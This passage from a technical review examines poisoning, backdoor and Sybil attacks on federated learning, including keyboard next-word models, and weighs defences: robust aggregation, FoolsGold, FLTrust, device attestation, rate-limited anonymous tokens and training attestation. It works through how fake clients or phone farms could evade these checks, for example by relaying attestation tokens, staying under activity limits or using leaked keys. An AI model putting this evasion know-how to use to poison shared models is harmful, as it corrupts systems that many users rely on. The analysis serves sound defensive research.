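Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a 10% share of malicious clients unrealistic for cross-device training, mainly because of the cost of a botnet that large. They put the practical maximum at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. These are order-of-magnitude estimates based on surveys of the field and discussions among experts, not measurements of how many clients attackers have compromised.

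Their experiments used more clients than most earlier work. They split each FEMNIST writer's data ten ways to get 34,000 clients, and divided Purchase among 5,000 clients and CIFAR-10 among 1,000. Training ran for 500 rounds on FEMNIST and Purchase and 1,000 on CIFAR-10.

They also designed stronger attacks, so that a good result would be better evidence that the defence works. In their model poisoning attack, a compromised client trains the model to increase its errors on real data instead of reducing them. It then scales the update to do as much harm as possible while still getting past the server's rule. In their data poisoning attack, the client trains on a very large number of wrongly labelled examples.

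At the practical shares, neither kind of attack lowered accuracy by more than one point on any of the three tasks when the server used norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Even when 1% of clients were malicious, the drop stayed below one point in most settings. The paper recommends norm bounding for production because it did as well as the more elaborate rules and takes no more computation than a plain average.

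To check whether slow poisoning would add up, they also ran the strongest model poisoning attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm bounding lost less than five points. The formula above would allow the attacker a total push of $5\tau$ in that time. A loss approaching five points would matter by their own standards, since they argue elsewhere that a fall of three to seven points would seriously hurt a provider. But this attacker had ten times the share of clients they consider practical for model poisoning.

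They also claim, more surprisingly, that even the plain average is safe at these shares, but the evidence for this is weaker. The preprint gives two different sets of losses for FEMNIST. According to the introduction, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowers accuracy by 2 points, from 83.4% to 81.4%, and model poisoning by 0.01% lowers it by 10, to 73.4%. According to the results section, accuracy without an attack is 82.3%, and data poisoning lowers it by about 5 points and model poisoning by about 2, so the two sections differ even on which attack is worse. If the introduction is right, the plain average is hardly robust, because one malicious client in 10,000 is enough to lower accuracy by 10 points.

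The paper has smaller problems too. Its data poisoning attack on FEMNIST gave each compromised client 20,000 examples, when an honest client had about 20. A later passage describes the damage as negligible when malicious clients have a thousand times the average client's data, even at a share of 1%. That is hard to reconcile with a loss of 2 or 5 points at 0.1%. The introduction also reports a result for CIFAR-10 at a share of 0.01%, which would be a tenth of a client out of 1,000. Presumably the simulation drew malicious clients at random in each round instead of fixing them in advance.

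None of this affects the results for norm bounding and the other robust rules, but those results apply only to untargeted attacks. In an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor into a federated model despite state-of-the-art defences. They also cite a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time in a next-word predictor trained with plain averaging. A provider that adopted norm bounding because of their experiments would have good evidence that a small botnet can't make its keyboard generally worse, but much less evidence that the botnet can't make it recommend a particular product.

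### The best round and the last round

Shejwalkar and colleagues' measure of damage also favours the plain average. They take the model's best accuracy in any round, with and without the attack, and report the difference. If a malicious client wrecks the model in round 400, the measure still uses the best accuracy from earlier rounds.

The paper itself reports that when the server takes a plain average of updates, a model poisoner stops all further learning as soon as it is selected. In the FEMNIST runs, the server selects 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, so if 0.01% of clients are model poisoners, it has a 92% chance of selecting one at least once. Most of those runs should therefore have ended with a useless model, but the reported loss was only 2 or 10 points.

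Cao and Gong object that security is about the worst case, and that a compromised client can ruin the final model if the server selects it near the end of training. They concede that this is unlikely when compromised clients are rare. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, the chance that the server selects at least one of them in the last ten rounds is only about 5% with 50 clients a round, but over 99% with 5,000.

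This objection doesn't apply if the server saves a copy of the model after every round, tests the copies and releases the best one. The highest accuracy reached in any round is then the right measure, because users get that model. The server can do even better by returning to the last good copy after a bad round and continuing training from there.

This works well only if few rounds include a malicious client. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and each round has 5,000 clients, 61% of rounds include no malicious client, so training would take about 1.6 times as long as usual. At 0.1%, fewer than 1% of rounds include none, and training would take about 150 times as long. Norm bounding achieves more with almost no overhead.

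Comparing the copies also requires a reliable test. A keyboard provider doesn't have its users' messages, and if it asks phones to score each copy on their own text, fake clients can report false scores. A backdoor may not lower accuracy at all, so the most accurate copy could still contain one.

Mozaffari and colleagues also score damage by the highest accuracy the model reached, but in their case this makes the attacks look weaker than they were. If a model under attack never rose above 49% accuracy in 2,000 rounds, its final accuracy can't have been higher than that and may have been lower.

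### The share each study assumes

These studies seem to contradict each other mostly because they tested different shares of malicious clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested a 10% share, at which their attacks were effective against norm bounding. Mozaffari and colleagues, whose paper shares an author (Houmansadr) with that one, tested no share below 5%. Cao and Gong accept that an attacker can usually compromise only about 0.01% of genuine clients, but they deny that this limits an attacker who can create fake ones. The disagreement is therefore about how many fake clients an attacker can enrol in a real system.

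Attack papers since 2025 have mostly continued to assume large shares of malicious clients. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) uses 50 clients, five of them malicious. It describes this 10% share as the usual benchmark and argues that it is realistic because Sybil attacks and botnets let one attacker control or simulate many users. But the same share of even the smallest Gboard population would require 89,000 fake clients.

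The stated share of malicious clients can also leave out the Sybils they create. In *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) start with 50 clients, of which the attacker controls 20, and call this 40%. Each of the 20 then creates five Sybils, so the attacker ends up with 120 clients out of 150, or 80%. In their lowest setting, labelled 4%, the attacker ends up with 12 clients out of 60, or 20%.

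*Federated Art Chase* (2026) tests data poisoning under plain averaging, with one, three, five and all ten of its ten clients malicious. The malicious clients follow the training program but relabel their pictures of circles as donuts, or add a white pattern to some pictures as a backdoor trigger. A separate random draw picks the malicious clients for each share. The three clients in the 30% run are not all among the five in the 50% run, so some of the difference between the runs may come from which clients the attacker controlled.

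Another recent paper, *XFED*, covers the range between 1% and 5%, which older studies leave out. Its cross-device test on the Purchase dataset had 10,000 clients, of which the server selected 1% in each round, and varied the malicious share from 1% to 30%. The damage grew with the share until the model was nearly unusable. In a separate cross-silo test, the FLTrust defence withstood the attack using a small trusted dataset on the server. Most providers of cross-device training would have to get such data from somewhere other than their users' phones.

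*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) tests backdoor attacks with malicious-client shares of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 10%. In its practical setting, the server samples malicious clients at random, the same way as honest ones, and they can see honest updates only where that would be realistic. This is closer to production than having the same malicious clients take part in every round. *SoK* (2025) finds that researchers often test defences against data poisoning and model poisoning separately, although a real attacker can choose whichever the server handles worse. To address this gap, it benchmarks more than 32 attacks and defences.

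These shares are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the population. Shejwalkar and colleagues use Gboard's roughly one billion installations, of which 0.01% would be 100,000 phones. But hijacked phones would be scattered across Gboard's many language models, whereas an attacker can set every fake client to the same language. If he managed to enrol 100,000 fakes alongside the 0.8 million genuine devices in the smallest population, they would make up 11% of that model's clients.

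## Telling fake clients apart by what they send

A provider could try to recognise fake clients by their updates, since the fakes all serve the same purpose. Honest users then wouldn't have to prove who they are. But looking for unusual updates doesn't work if the attacker sends most of the updates.

### When the fakes are the majority

Suppose five honest phones send +0.1, +0.2, +0.2, +0.2 and +0.3, and every fake client sends −10. With four fakes there are nine updates, and the median is the fifth in order, +0.1, which is the lowest honest value. With six fakes there are eleven updates, and the median is the sixth in order, −10, which the attacker chose.

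| Rule | Step with four fakes | Step with six fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −4.33 | −5.36 |
| Median | +0.10 | −10 |
| Trimmed mean, trimming as much as possible | +0.10 | −10 |
| Norm bounding, $\tau = 0.5$ | −0.11 | −0.18 |

Krum also fails, because it picks the update closest to its neighbours and the six fakes are identical. Once the fakes are a majority, the median and the trimmed mean do even worse than the plain average, because they discard all the honest values. With norm bounding, the fakes still reverse the model's direction in both cases, but the step stays small because the rule limits the size of every update without trying to identify the honest ones.

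A better formula can't solve this if the server has only one round of updates. The server would have received the same eleven numbers if six honest phones had sent −10 and five fakes had sent values around +0.2.

Multi-Krum can fail even when fake clients are not a majority. Fung and colleagues found that it performed especially badly when each honest client held data for a different digit. Multi-Krum removed honest clients because their updates were far apart, while the Sybils' updates were close together.

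### FoolsGold

Fung and colleagues designed a defence called FoolsGold that treats this closeness as a warning sign. It lowers the weight of clients whose updates resemble one another, however many of them there are. The server first adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far:

$$H_i = \sum_t \Delta_{i,t}$$

Two Sybils' updates may differ in any one round because each trains on a random selection of its examples. Over many rounds these differences tend to cancel out, leaving the direction in which both are pushing. The server then compares each pair of histories by their cosine similarity:

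$$s_{ij} = \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i\rVert\,\lVert H_j\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two clients' update histories is 1 if the histories point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Their lengths don't affect it. A Sybil can easily send longer or shorter updates, but changing their direction makes the attack less effective. The server can also give more weight to the parameters that most affect the model's output, so that Sybils can't look different just by varying the unimportant ones.

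Let $v_i$ be client $i$'s highest similarity to any other client. An honest client may happen to resemble a Sybil, so whenever $v_j > v_i$, the server multiplies $s_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning. Each client then gets the weight

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j s_{ij}$$

The server scales the weights so that the largest is 1. It then replaces each weight $\alpha_i$ with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$, where $\kappa$ is an adjustable constant, and sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1. If $\kappa$ is 1, weights below about 0.38 become 0 and weights above about 0.62 become 1. The server multiplies each update by its client's new weight and adds the results to the model.

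If two Sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other and an honest client has a similarity of 0.30 to each of them, pardoning reduces the 0.30 to 0.09. The honest client's weight is then 0.91 and each Sybil's is 0.02. Scaling changes these weights to 1 and 0.022, and the last step reduces the Sybils' weights to 0. Without that step, a hundred such Sybils would together have more than twice the honest client's weight.

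In one test, Fung and colleagues set 990 Sybils against ten honest clients on the MNIST digits. FoolsGold stopped the attack, but the attack succeeded when they removed FoolsGold's last step. FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because there was no accomplice sending similar updates. They therefore suggest combining it with Multi-Krum, set to guard against one malicious client. In their test, the combination stopped a lone attacker and five Sybils at the same time.

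### Honest clients have to differ more than Sybils

FoolsGold assumes that honest clients differ from one another more than Sybils do. This is plausible for a keyboard, because people type different things. The assumption also held in tests on digits and faces where all the honest clients had similar data, because the randomness of training made their updates different enough. The attack succeeded on fewer than 1% of the targeted images.

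The Sybils in those tests trained normally on mislabelled pictures. Fung and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot get past FoolsGold by changing only the Sybils' data and must alter their updates directly. FoolsGold therefore stops data poisoning more easily than model poisoning.

A model poisoner can make his Sybils look different from one another, but this weakens their combined influence on the model. In an earlier version of the paper, Fung and colleagues estimated that Sybils which kept their similarity very low would need to outnumber the honest clients opposing them by at least ten to one, whereas a bare majority would be enough under plain averaging. They concede that an attacker with enough Sybils can defeat FoolsGold. Needing more Sybils may deter someone who has to break into each phone, but is less of an obstacle to someone who can create clients easily.

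The method is also poorly suited to phones. The Japanese keyboard model used about 19.5 million updates from 8.5 million phones, an average of 2.3 per phone, so most histories would have been very short even if the server could have recognised returning phones. FoolsGold can run without histories, and did in most of the published tests, but Fung and colleagues found that it needed them when the Sybils' updates varied a lot between rounds. In a round of 6,500 phones, the server would have to compare 21 million pairs, while the FoolsGold speed tests stopped at 50 clients, or 1,225 pairs. The server also has to see each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents.

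### A test on hospital records

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* tested FoolsGold against three kinds of Sybils. The study divided 546,028 adult admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, among ten simulated hospitals. The model used seven facts, such as age and the number of diagnoses, to predict whether a patient died in hospital. All the hospitals took part in each of 50 rounds. From the tenth round, 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils joined them, making up 17% to 60% of the participants.

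Only 2.2% of the admissions ended in death, so a model that always predicted survival would be right about 98% of the time. The study therefore measured AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the model tends to assign higher risk to the patients who survived.

In the first attack, all the Sybils sent the same random update. The median held at 0.892 when a third of the participants were Sybils but fell to 0.500 when half were. With half, Krum and the trimmed mean did worse than guessing, even though the study had set each to the true number of Sybils, or as close to it as the rule allowed. FoolsGold stayed at 0.888 for every share of Sybils, including 60%.

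In the second attack, the Sybils trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. This attack is harder to detect because its updates come from the same training procedure as the honest ones. The next table gives the AUC for two proportions of Sybils.

| Rule | 33% Sybils | 50% Sybils |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Norm clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
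| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |

The norm clipping in this study scales updates down to the median length in the round, unlike norm bounding with a fixed limit. If Sybils are the majority in a round, they can raise that median by sending longer updates.

FoolsGold failed against the third attack, in which each Sybil sent a different variation of the same random update. With only five Sybils, its AUC fell to 0.464. The honest hospitals were learning from similar patients, so their updates resembled one another more than the Sybils' did, and FoolsGold reduced the hospitals' weight. The Sybils had a third of the total weight in round 10 and all of it by round 26.

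This result may make FoolsGold look weaker than it is, because the study tested it without its optional weighting of the important parameters. Fung and colleagues had found that this weighting stopped a similar attack on MNIST. But it is unclear whether it would have helped here, because the Sybils in that attack varied mainly unimportant parameters, while those in the hospital study varied all of them. The fake updates were also much longer than honest ones. Limiting their length would have slowed the damage but not restored the honest hospitals' weight.

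Krum did well against the same kind of Sybils, with an AUC of 0.897 even when they made up half the participants. Their varied updates were too far apart for Krum to select one. The study found no single amount of variation that defeated every rule, but an attacker who knows which rule the server uses can choose the amount to suit it.

### Checking the hospitals

The study compared these rules with an identity check. A trusted issuer, such as a licensing board or health ministry, verifies each hospital and signs a digital credential for it. A program on a blockchain keeps the list of approved hospitals, and the server averages only the updates that those hospitals have registered on the blockchain.

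The gate rejected all 15,785 updates that Sybils tried to register, and the AUC was 0.873, compared with 0.874 without an attack. The paper acknowledges that this result follows from the design, because a rejected update can't affect the average, but the experiment does confirm that the software enforces the rule. If a careless or corrupt issuer approves hospitals that don't exist, though, Sybils can get their updates past the gate.

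According to the paper, the server could keep Sybils out just as well without the blockchain by checking ordinary digital certificates, at negligible cost. The blockchain's advantage is that every hospital can check whom the operator admitted. At the prices the paper assumes, the blockchain would cost about $28 a round for ten hospitals on Ethereum's main network, or 14 cents on a cheaper network built on top of it.

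A verified hospital can still turn malicious. To test this, the study had the largest hospital reverse the outcomes in its training data. With the gate and a plain average, the AUC in three runs was 0.886, 0.874 and 0.480. When the two largest hospitals reversed their outcomes, it was 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. Larger hospitals are especially dangerous as insiders because they have more weight in the average.

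With the gate and the median together, the AUC averaged 0.894 with one malicious hospital and 0.893 with two. The study recommends this combination because the gate keeps the Sybils from becoming a majority, and the median can then withstand a few malicious insiders. The study did not test insiders who collude on a more sophisticated attack or try to insert a backdoor.

### Attackers who do not coordinate

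Malicious clients can pursue the same goal without sending similar updates. In *XFED*, malware takes over genuine clients, and each client constructs a harmful update from its own data without contacting the others.

With 20% of the clients malicious, the stronger version of the attack lowered accuracy under FoolsGold by between 5 percentage points (in one test on Fashion-MNIST) and 56 (on the Purchase data with 100 clients). The loss on Purchase was only 11 points with 10,000 clients. FoolsGold's protection is unstable, according to the paper. In a further test on MNIST, it did poorly against a few attackers, better against more, and then worse again as their share kept rising.

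FLTrust did best in the same comparison, where XFED's attack lowered its accuracy by at most nine points. Its server trains on a small trusted dataset and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction to its own. This avoids the problem of a malicious majority, because the server has independent evidence of what a good update looks like. But the trusted data has to be representative. With a less balanced selection of trusted examples, accuracy on Purchase fell from 74% to 62%. In a federation of hospitals, the server would need real patient records, which the hospitals joined to avoid sharing.

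### Updates cannot show how many people sent them

Nobody can tell from updates alone how many people or devices sent them. A thousand phones may send nearly the same update because a thousand people forwarded the same joke, or because one person is running a thousand copies of the app. If FoolsGold reduces the weight of these updates, it stops the attacker but would also discount the thousand honest users. Different updates don't prove that there are different users either, since one person can give each copy different text or vary the updates directly.

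The server can still use the updates to limit each client's influence, as norm bounding and FLTrust do. But an attacker whose updates pass these checks gains influence with every client he adds. The server needs evidence from outside the updates to know whether a thousand clients belong to a thousand people, or even run on a thousand phones.

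## What device attestation proves

In the federated learning system that Bonawitz and colleagues at Google described in 2019, devices take part anonymously, so the server can't ask users to log in. Instead, it uses Android's remote attestation to check that a genuine device is running the genuine app. Bonawitz and colleagues claim only that this gives "some protection" against poisoning by compromised devices. They don't address content farms that steer the model with phones nobody has tampered with.

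Checking the device and the app does more against model poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the update, than against data poisoning, where the attacker supplies false training data. The official app computes and clips its update as intended, but it does the same when the text it trains on is made up.

### One attestation, step by step

Attestation depends on a secret key that the phone's ordinary software can't read. Without one, an altered phone could send the same report as a genuine phone. On Android, this key is usually in a trusted execution environment on the main processor. Some phones also have a separate tamper-resistant chip for such keys, an option that Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) calls the most secure.

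A-SIT Plus, an Austrian security firm, and Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* describe how an app's server uses the hardware:

1. The server sends the app a fresh random number, called the challenge.
2. The app asks the secure hardware to create a new pair of keys, one private and one public, and passes on the challenge.
3. The hardware signs a certificate that contains the new public key, the challenge, the state in which the phone started up and the identity of the app.
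4. The app sends the server this certificate and the chain of certificates above it. Each one vouches for the key that signed the one below, and the top one, the root, belongs to Google.
5. The server checks every signature, confirms that the root is Google's and looks up each certificate on a public list of revoked ones.
6. The server compares the contents with what it expects and decides whether to accept the client.

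The challenge prevents an attacker from reusing an old certificate. The checks have to run on the server because a compromised phone could approve itself. An attacker can also add his own certificates to the bottom of a genuine chain, so in the fifth step the server should trust only the attestation statement nearest the root.

The server now knows that a certain private key is in genuine hardware, but it still has to connect an update to that key. The phone can do this by signing the update $\Delta$ together with a fresh challenge $c$:

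$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{private key}}\big(\mathrm{hash}(c \mid \Delta)\big)$$

The server checks $\sigma$ with the public key from the certificate. The check fails if anyone changes the update after the phone signs it. The signature doesn't show how the phone produced $\Delta$, so the server has to rely on the app's identity for that.

Device attestation provides weaker evidence about the app than about the phone. The hardware has its own record of how the phone started up, but it relies on the operating system to identify the app requesting a key. Google therefore describes the link to the app as only as secure as the operating system.

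### Play Integrity and App Attest

Google also offers developers a service, Play Integrity, that makes these checks for them. It replaces SafetyNet, which Google was due to shut down by January 2025, according to Bitdefender's *Device Integrity checking mechanism*. The app requests a token and passes it to its own server, which reads Google's verdict on the device, the app and the user's account. The server then decides what to do with the verdict, since Google doesn't block anyone itself.

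Google's *Integrity verdicts* defines three main labels for a phone. Their meaning depends on the Android version, according to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*. The table refers to the bootloader, which is the program that starts the operating system. An owner who unlocks it can install a system that the maker has not approved.

| Label | Android 13 or later | Android 12 or earlier |
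|---|---|---|
| Strong | Meets the "device" standard and has had a security update in the past year | Hardware proof that the phone started up with an intact system |
| Device | Hardware proof that the bootloader is locked and the system is a certified one | Hardware proof if available, otherwise a check by software |
| Basic | A physical device with a Google-backed key, whose system may be altered | Basic checks of the system |

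A device can also get no label, either because Google finds signs of attack on it or because it is an emulator that fails the checks.

The stricter rules in the column for newer phones are recent. Google announced them in December 2024 and moved all apps to them in May 2025, according to Android Enterprise Community's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes*. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* estimated that the hardware requirement would remove the "device" label in about 0.4% of cases, because the service already used hardware evidence on most of those phones. The requirement for a recent security update was expected to remove about 14.5% of "strong" responses. A provider that requires "strong" therefore turns away many honest users' phones, a loss to weigh against the attackers it stops.

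In October 2025 the Android Developers Blog (2025) described two optional signals relevant to fake clients. One indicates whether a device has recently requested an unusual number of tokens. The other, device recall, lets developers recognise devices they have flagged before.

Google scheduled a new root certificate to start signing in February 2026 and to replace the old one by 10 April on phones that can receive new attestation keys over the internet. Older phones, whose keys came from the factory, continue to use the old root. A server that verifies attestations itself has to trust both roots, or it will reject genuine phones.

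Apple's counterpart is App Attest, introduced with iOS 14 in 2020. The app creates a key in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in the phone. Apple then certifies that the key belongs to a genuine Apple device and a genuine copy of the app. The server checks this certificate once, and the app signs later requests with the same key. Each signature includes a counter that goes up with every use, so the server can detect replays. App Attest doesn't explicitly report whether the operating system is intact, and Apple cautions that it can't reliably detect a compromised one.

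### Five claims

A provider would like attestation to establish five things about its clients, and the services support them to very different degrees.

| Claim | Android Key Attestation | Play Integrity | App Attest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hardware is genuine | Yes, if the chain ends at Google's root | Yes on Android 13 or later, less certain before | Yes |
| The system is unmodified | Shows how the phone started up | Yes with the "device" or "strong" label, subject to Android version | No explicit verdict |
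| The app is genuine | Yes, if the operating system is honest | Yes, by comparison with Google Play's records | Yes, if the operating system is honest |
| One device counts once | No | No, but it offers an activity level and three stored bits | No, but Apple offers a rough count of keys and two stored bits |
| The data is honest | No | No | No |

The services were built to support the first three claims, which concern what is running. The fourth claim matters most against Sybils, since a thousand valid attestations may all come from one phone. None of the services can support the fifth, because none of them examines the data the app trains on.

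A phone that gets only the "basic" label is a physical device, but Google cannot guarantee that it isn't relaying requests for a virtual one. A server that accepts "basic" therefore knows that a real phone exists somewhere, but knows little about the client that sent the update.

### Four attackers

An emulator on its own fails the first claim because it has no secure hardware with a Google-backed key. It can produce a correctly formatted certificate chain, but the chain won't end at Google's root, and Play Integrity will normally give the emulator no label. Play Integrity has a separate label for emulators that run Google Play Games on a PC, but a keyboard provider has no reason to accept it.

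Google reports that high-volume abusers commonly obtain valid attestation results from real devices and supply them to bots on emulators and rooted phones. Including a hash of the update in the attestation request makes this harder, because the token then works only for that update. The attacker then needs a phone that passes the checks but requests tokens for updates it did not compute.

The activity signal is meant to expose phones that do this, but it is coarse. Play Integrity sorts devices into four levels by how many standard requests the app has made on them in the past hour. The lowest level covers up to 10 requests and the highest more than 50. If a provider asks each client for one token a day and accepts any device in the lowest level, one phone could supply tokens for 240 clients without leaving that level. A farm of 1,100 phones, the size of Doublespeed's, could supply them for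 264,000. Beside the 0.8 million genuine devices in the smallest Gboard population, that would be a malicious share of 25%, which shows how much depends on the fourth claim. The calculation assumes that the attacker has found a way to make genuine phones vouch for other updates, and that the provider has no other check.

Genuine phones in a rack pass every check on hardware, system and app, as long as their operator leaves them unaltered. Play Integrity has an optional warning about other apps that could control the device, which might catch a farm that uses such apps to run its phones. Without that warning, the server can stop an operator from passing off 1,100 phones as 264,000, but it has no grounds for treating the 1,100 as one participant.

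Attestation restricts what the farm can send. To fabricate updates, the operator would have to alter the app or the system, and the phones would then lose the label. He can only feed false text to the unmodified app, which cannot produce an update like the −10 in the earlier example.

Whether attestation detects malware on a stranger's phone depends on how deep the malware goes. If it has replaced the operating system, the start-up check should reveal it. If it is an ordinary app that types through the keyboard, the system is intact and the "device" label is correct. A record of a clean start doesn't rule out malware that broke into the system later, although Google also looks for signs of tampering in some cases.

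Developers can check whether Google's malware scanner is switched on and has found anything, but the scanner detects only malware Google knows. The "strong" label excludes phones with very old software but admits one last updated eleven months ago, which lacks fixes for any flaw discovered since.

Attestation does not detect false text typed into a genuine app. Someone who types the same slogan two hundred times passes attestation as easily as he passes an identity check. His phone, operating system and app all match the attestation, so requiring a stricter label would make no difference.

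### Counting phones that must stay anonymous

Counting each phone only once requires someone to recognise it when it comes back. But a training server that can recognise phones can also link each phone's updates over time, and Bonawitz and colleagues wanted clients to be anonymous.

The design of attestation hardware can make it hard for a server to count devices. Google describes two ways to stop servers from linking requests from the same device, intended for people who keep several digital identity cards on one phone. Many phones can share one attestation key, so that a signature shows only that the phone belongs to a large batch, or the hardware can create random keys with no visible connection to one another. In both cases, a thousand requests from one phone may look the same as requests from a thousand phones, which makes Sybils harder to limit.

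Device recall is a compromise between recognizing returning devices and protecting users' privacy. Google's *Detect repeat abuse using device recall (beta)* explains that a developer can store three bits for each device on Google's servers. The bits survive a reset of the phone and last for three years after the developer last reads or changes them. The developer sees only these bits and no device identifier, so it can sort devices into eight groups but can't tell apart two devices in the same group. Google forbids developers to use the bits to track people.

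A provider could use one of the bits to mark phones that have already contributed. This would suit Gboard's newer design, in which each phone uploads its data once, better than the older one with thousands of rounds. The provider can also see the month in which a bit last changed, so it could reset the marks for the next model. However, a change can take up to 30 seconds to show, so the provider would also need to guard against several uploads in quick succession. All of a developer's apps would share the same three bits, which are too few for a company that trains dozens of models to give each model its own.

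Anonymous rate-limited tokens limit how many updates each phone can submit, without revealing to the training server which phone a token belongs to. A separate issuer identifies the phone, checks its attestation and gives it, for example, one token a day. The phone later attaches a token to an update, and the server refuses any token it has seen before.

The issuer must not be able to recognise its own tokens, or it could tell the server who sent what. The classic solution is the blind signature, which David Chaum invented in the early 1980s. The phone picks a random serial number $x$ and hides its hash by multiplying it by a random factor $r$, raised to the issuer's public exponent $e$. The issuer signs the hidden number $b$ with its secret exponent $d$, and the phone divides out $r$:

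$$b = \mathrm{hash}(x)\,r^{e}, \qquad b^{d} = \mathrm{hash}(x)^{d}\,r, \qquad s = \frac{b^{d}}{r} = \mathrm{hash}(x)^{d} \pmod N$$

The modulus $N$ is public, and the issuer chooses $e$ and $d$ so that raising a number to one power and then the other gives the original number. Anyone can therefore check a token by confirming that $s^e$ equals $\mathrm{hash}(x)$.

This example uses $N = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$, which are far too small to be secure. If the hash is 5 and the phone picks $r = 2$, it computes $5 \times 2^3 = 40$ and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 7. The issuer computes $7^7$ and returns its remainder, 28. The phone divides this by $r$ to get 14. The server computes $14^3 = 2744$, whose remainder is 5, so the token is valid. The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the server has seen 5 and 14. A different hash with another choice of $r$ could also have produced 7,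 so the issuer and server can't use these numbers to link the token to the phone, even if they share them.

The Internet Engineering Task Force standardised a family of such tokens in 2024 under the name Privacy Pass. Rate-limited variants let one credential produce a fixed number of unlinkable tokens.

For federated learning, the main benefit is a limit on how many fake clients an attacker can get accepted with one phone. If the issuer allows each phone one token a day, an attacker can still pass that token to an emulator, but it will admit only one client instead of 240. A limit over the whole training period would also reduce the advantage of phones that are always charging. Phones that contributed to the Japanese Gboard model did so 2.3 times on average, so a limit of three or four would not affect most of them. The server would enforce this limit, which would replace the timer on the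 phone.

Phones could save up tokens and use them all in one round unless the tokens expire. If only one phone requests a token in a given minute and one update arrives just afterwards, the timing identifies the phone even though the cryptography hides the link. This matters more when one company both issues the tokens and runs the training server, as Google would for Gboard. The issuer could also identify people by signing each person's tokens with a different key, so phones need a way to check that everyone gets the same one. Tokens are also issued per phone, so a farm of 1,100 phones still gets 1,100 times as many as a person with one.

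### Leaked keys, late revocations and old phones

A server that makes all the right checks can still accept a false attestation, because the system those checks rely on sometimes fails. Google has documented several kinds of failure, but its developer pages don't include figures for how often these failures let attackers through.

A leaked attestation key is the most serious problem for a count of clients. Anyone who has the key can validly sign statements for phones that don't exist, so an attacker can create identities without having any device. When Google (2019) set up its present revocation list, it listed accidental disclosure, mishandling and suspected extraction by an attacker among the reasons for revoking a key. Google has since said that it learns of leaks from unusual attestation data, security researchers, and keys posted on social media and other public sites.

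The problem depends on how keys get into phones. With the older method, the manufacturer installs them in the factory, and somebody can copy them along the way. The newer method, remote key provisioning, certifies keys that the phone's own hardware created. Google says leaks affect only the older method, and it requires the newer one on phones that launch with Android 16. But phones with factory keys will be in use for years, and a server that accepts them remains exposed to the leaks.

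Revocation also takes time. Google normally adds a leaked key to its revocation list within several days of discovering the leak, but it may take longer if the affected phones can securely receive new keys first. Google also considers how many devices a revocation would affect. When many phones share a key to protect their owners' privacy, revoking it after one leak affects all of them. With remote provisioning, Google can revoke the key of a single device.

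A delay of several days matters more in training than it does to a bank, which can reverse a payment. Google collected the uploads for the Japanese keyboard model in about six days, so an attacker with a leaked key might have finished before the key appeared on the list. Under the older design, the attacker's updates would already be part of the model. A provider that stores uploads before training could in principle remove the suspect ones later, if it had recorded which key was used to attest each one.

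The third kind of failure occurs when a provider deliberately accepts weaker checks to keep users whose old phones can't pass the newer ones. Android did not require hardware attestation until version 8. On phones that launched before version 7, software imitates it and signs the result with a key published in Android's source code, so the signature proves nothing. Play Integrity falls back on software checks for some phones with Android 12 or earlier. An attacker will imitate whichever kind of phone has the weakest checks that the server accepts.

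Newer phones have gaps too. Google can issue temporary verdicts based on other signals when the hardware evidence is unavailable, and it advises developers to plan for service outages. A bank might refuse transactions during an outage, but a provider that trains models can wait, because nobody notices if a round of training starts a few hours late. Federated learning can therefore be stricter about attestation than most apps.

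### Attesting the training

Ordinary attestation identifies the app and leaves the server to assume that it trained correctly. Two research systems try to prove the training itself.

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes Sentinel, a system designed for military and other critical uses. The developer adds code to the training program that reports what the program does as it runs. A recorder inside the device's trusted execution environment logs the order in which parts of the program run and every use of important variables. Once training begins, the training data, learning rate and similar settings must stay the same, and only the proper training steps may change the model's parameters.

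At the end of the round, the recorder signs a single hash covering both logs, the update and the server's challenge. The server compares the logs with the correct sequence and discards the update if they differ. An attacker who jumps to their own program or swaps the finished update leaves a trace in the logs or makes the signature invalid.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated clients over 30 rounds. In one test on CIFAR-10, where each client had pictures from only half the classes, the attacker replaced honest updates with ones containing a backdoor. The backdoor worked on 67.8% of the test pictures under plain averaging and on 26.5% under FLTrust. With Sentinel, it never worked in any test. This follows largely from the design, since the server discards every update that fails the check, and all the simulated attacks were of the kind the recorder is designed to detect. Zhang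 and colleagues also claim the highest accuracy under untargeted attacks, but in one of their CIFAR-10 tests median aggregation reached 68.5% and Sentinel 67.2%.

On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, the recording made training 8.7% to 20% slower and used less than 1% more memory. The server needed at most 6.3 milliseconds to check a report, so checking a round of 6,500 phones one after another would take at most about 41 seconds. Phones train while idle and charging, so training that takes up to 20% longer is probably tolerable.

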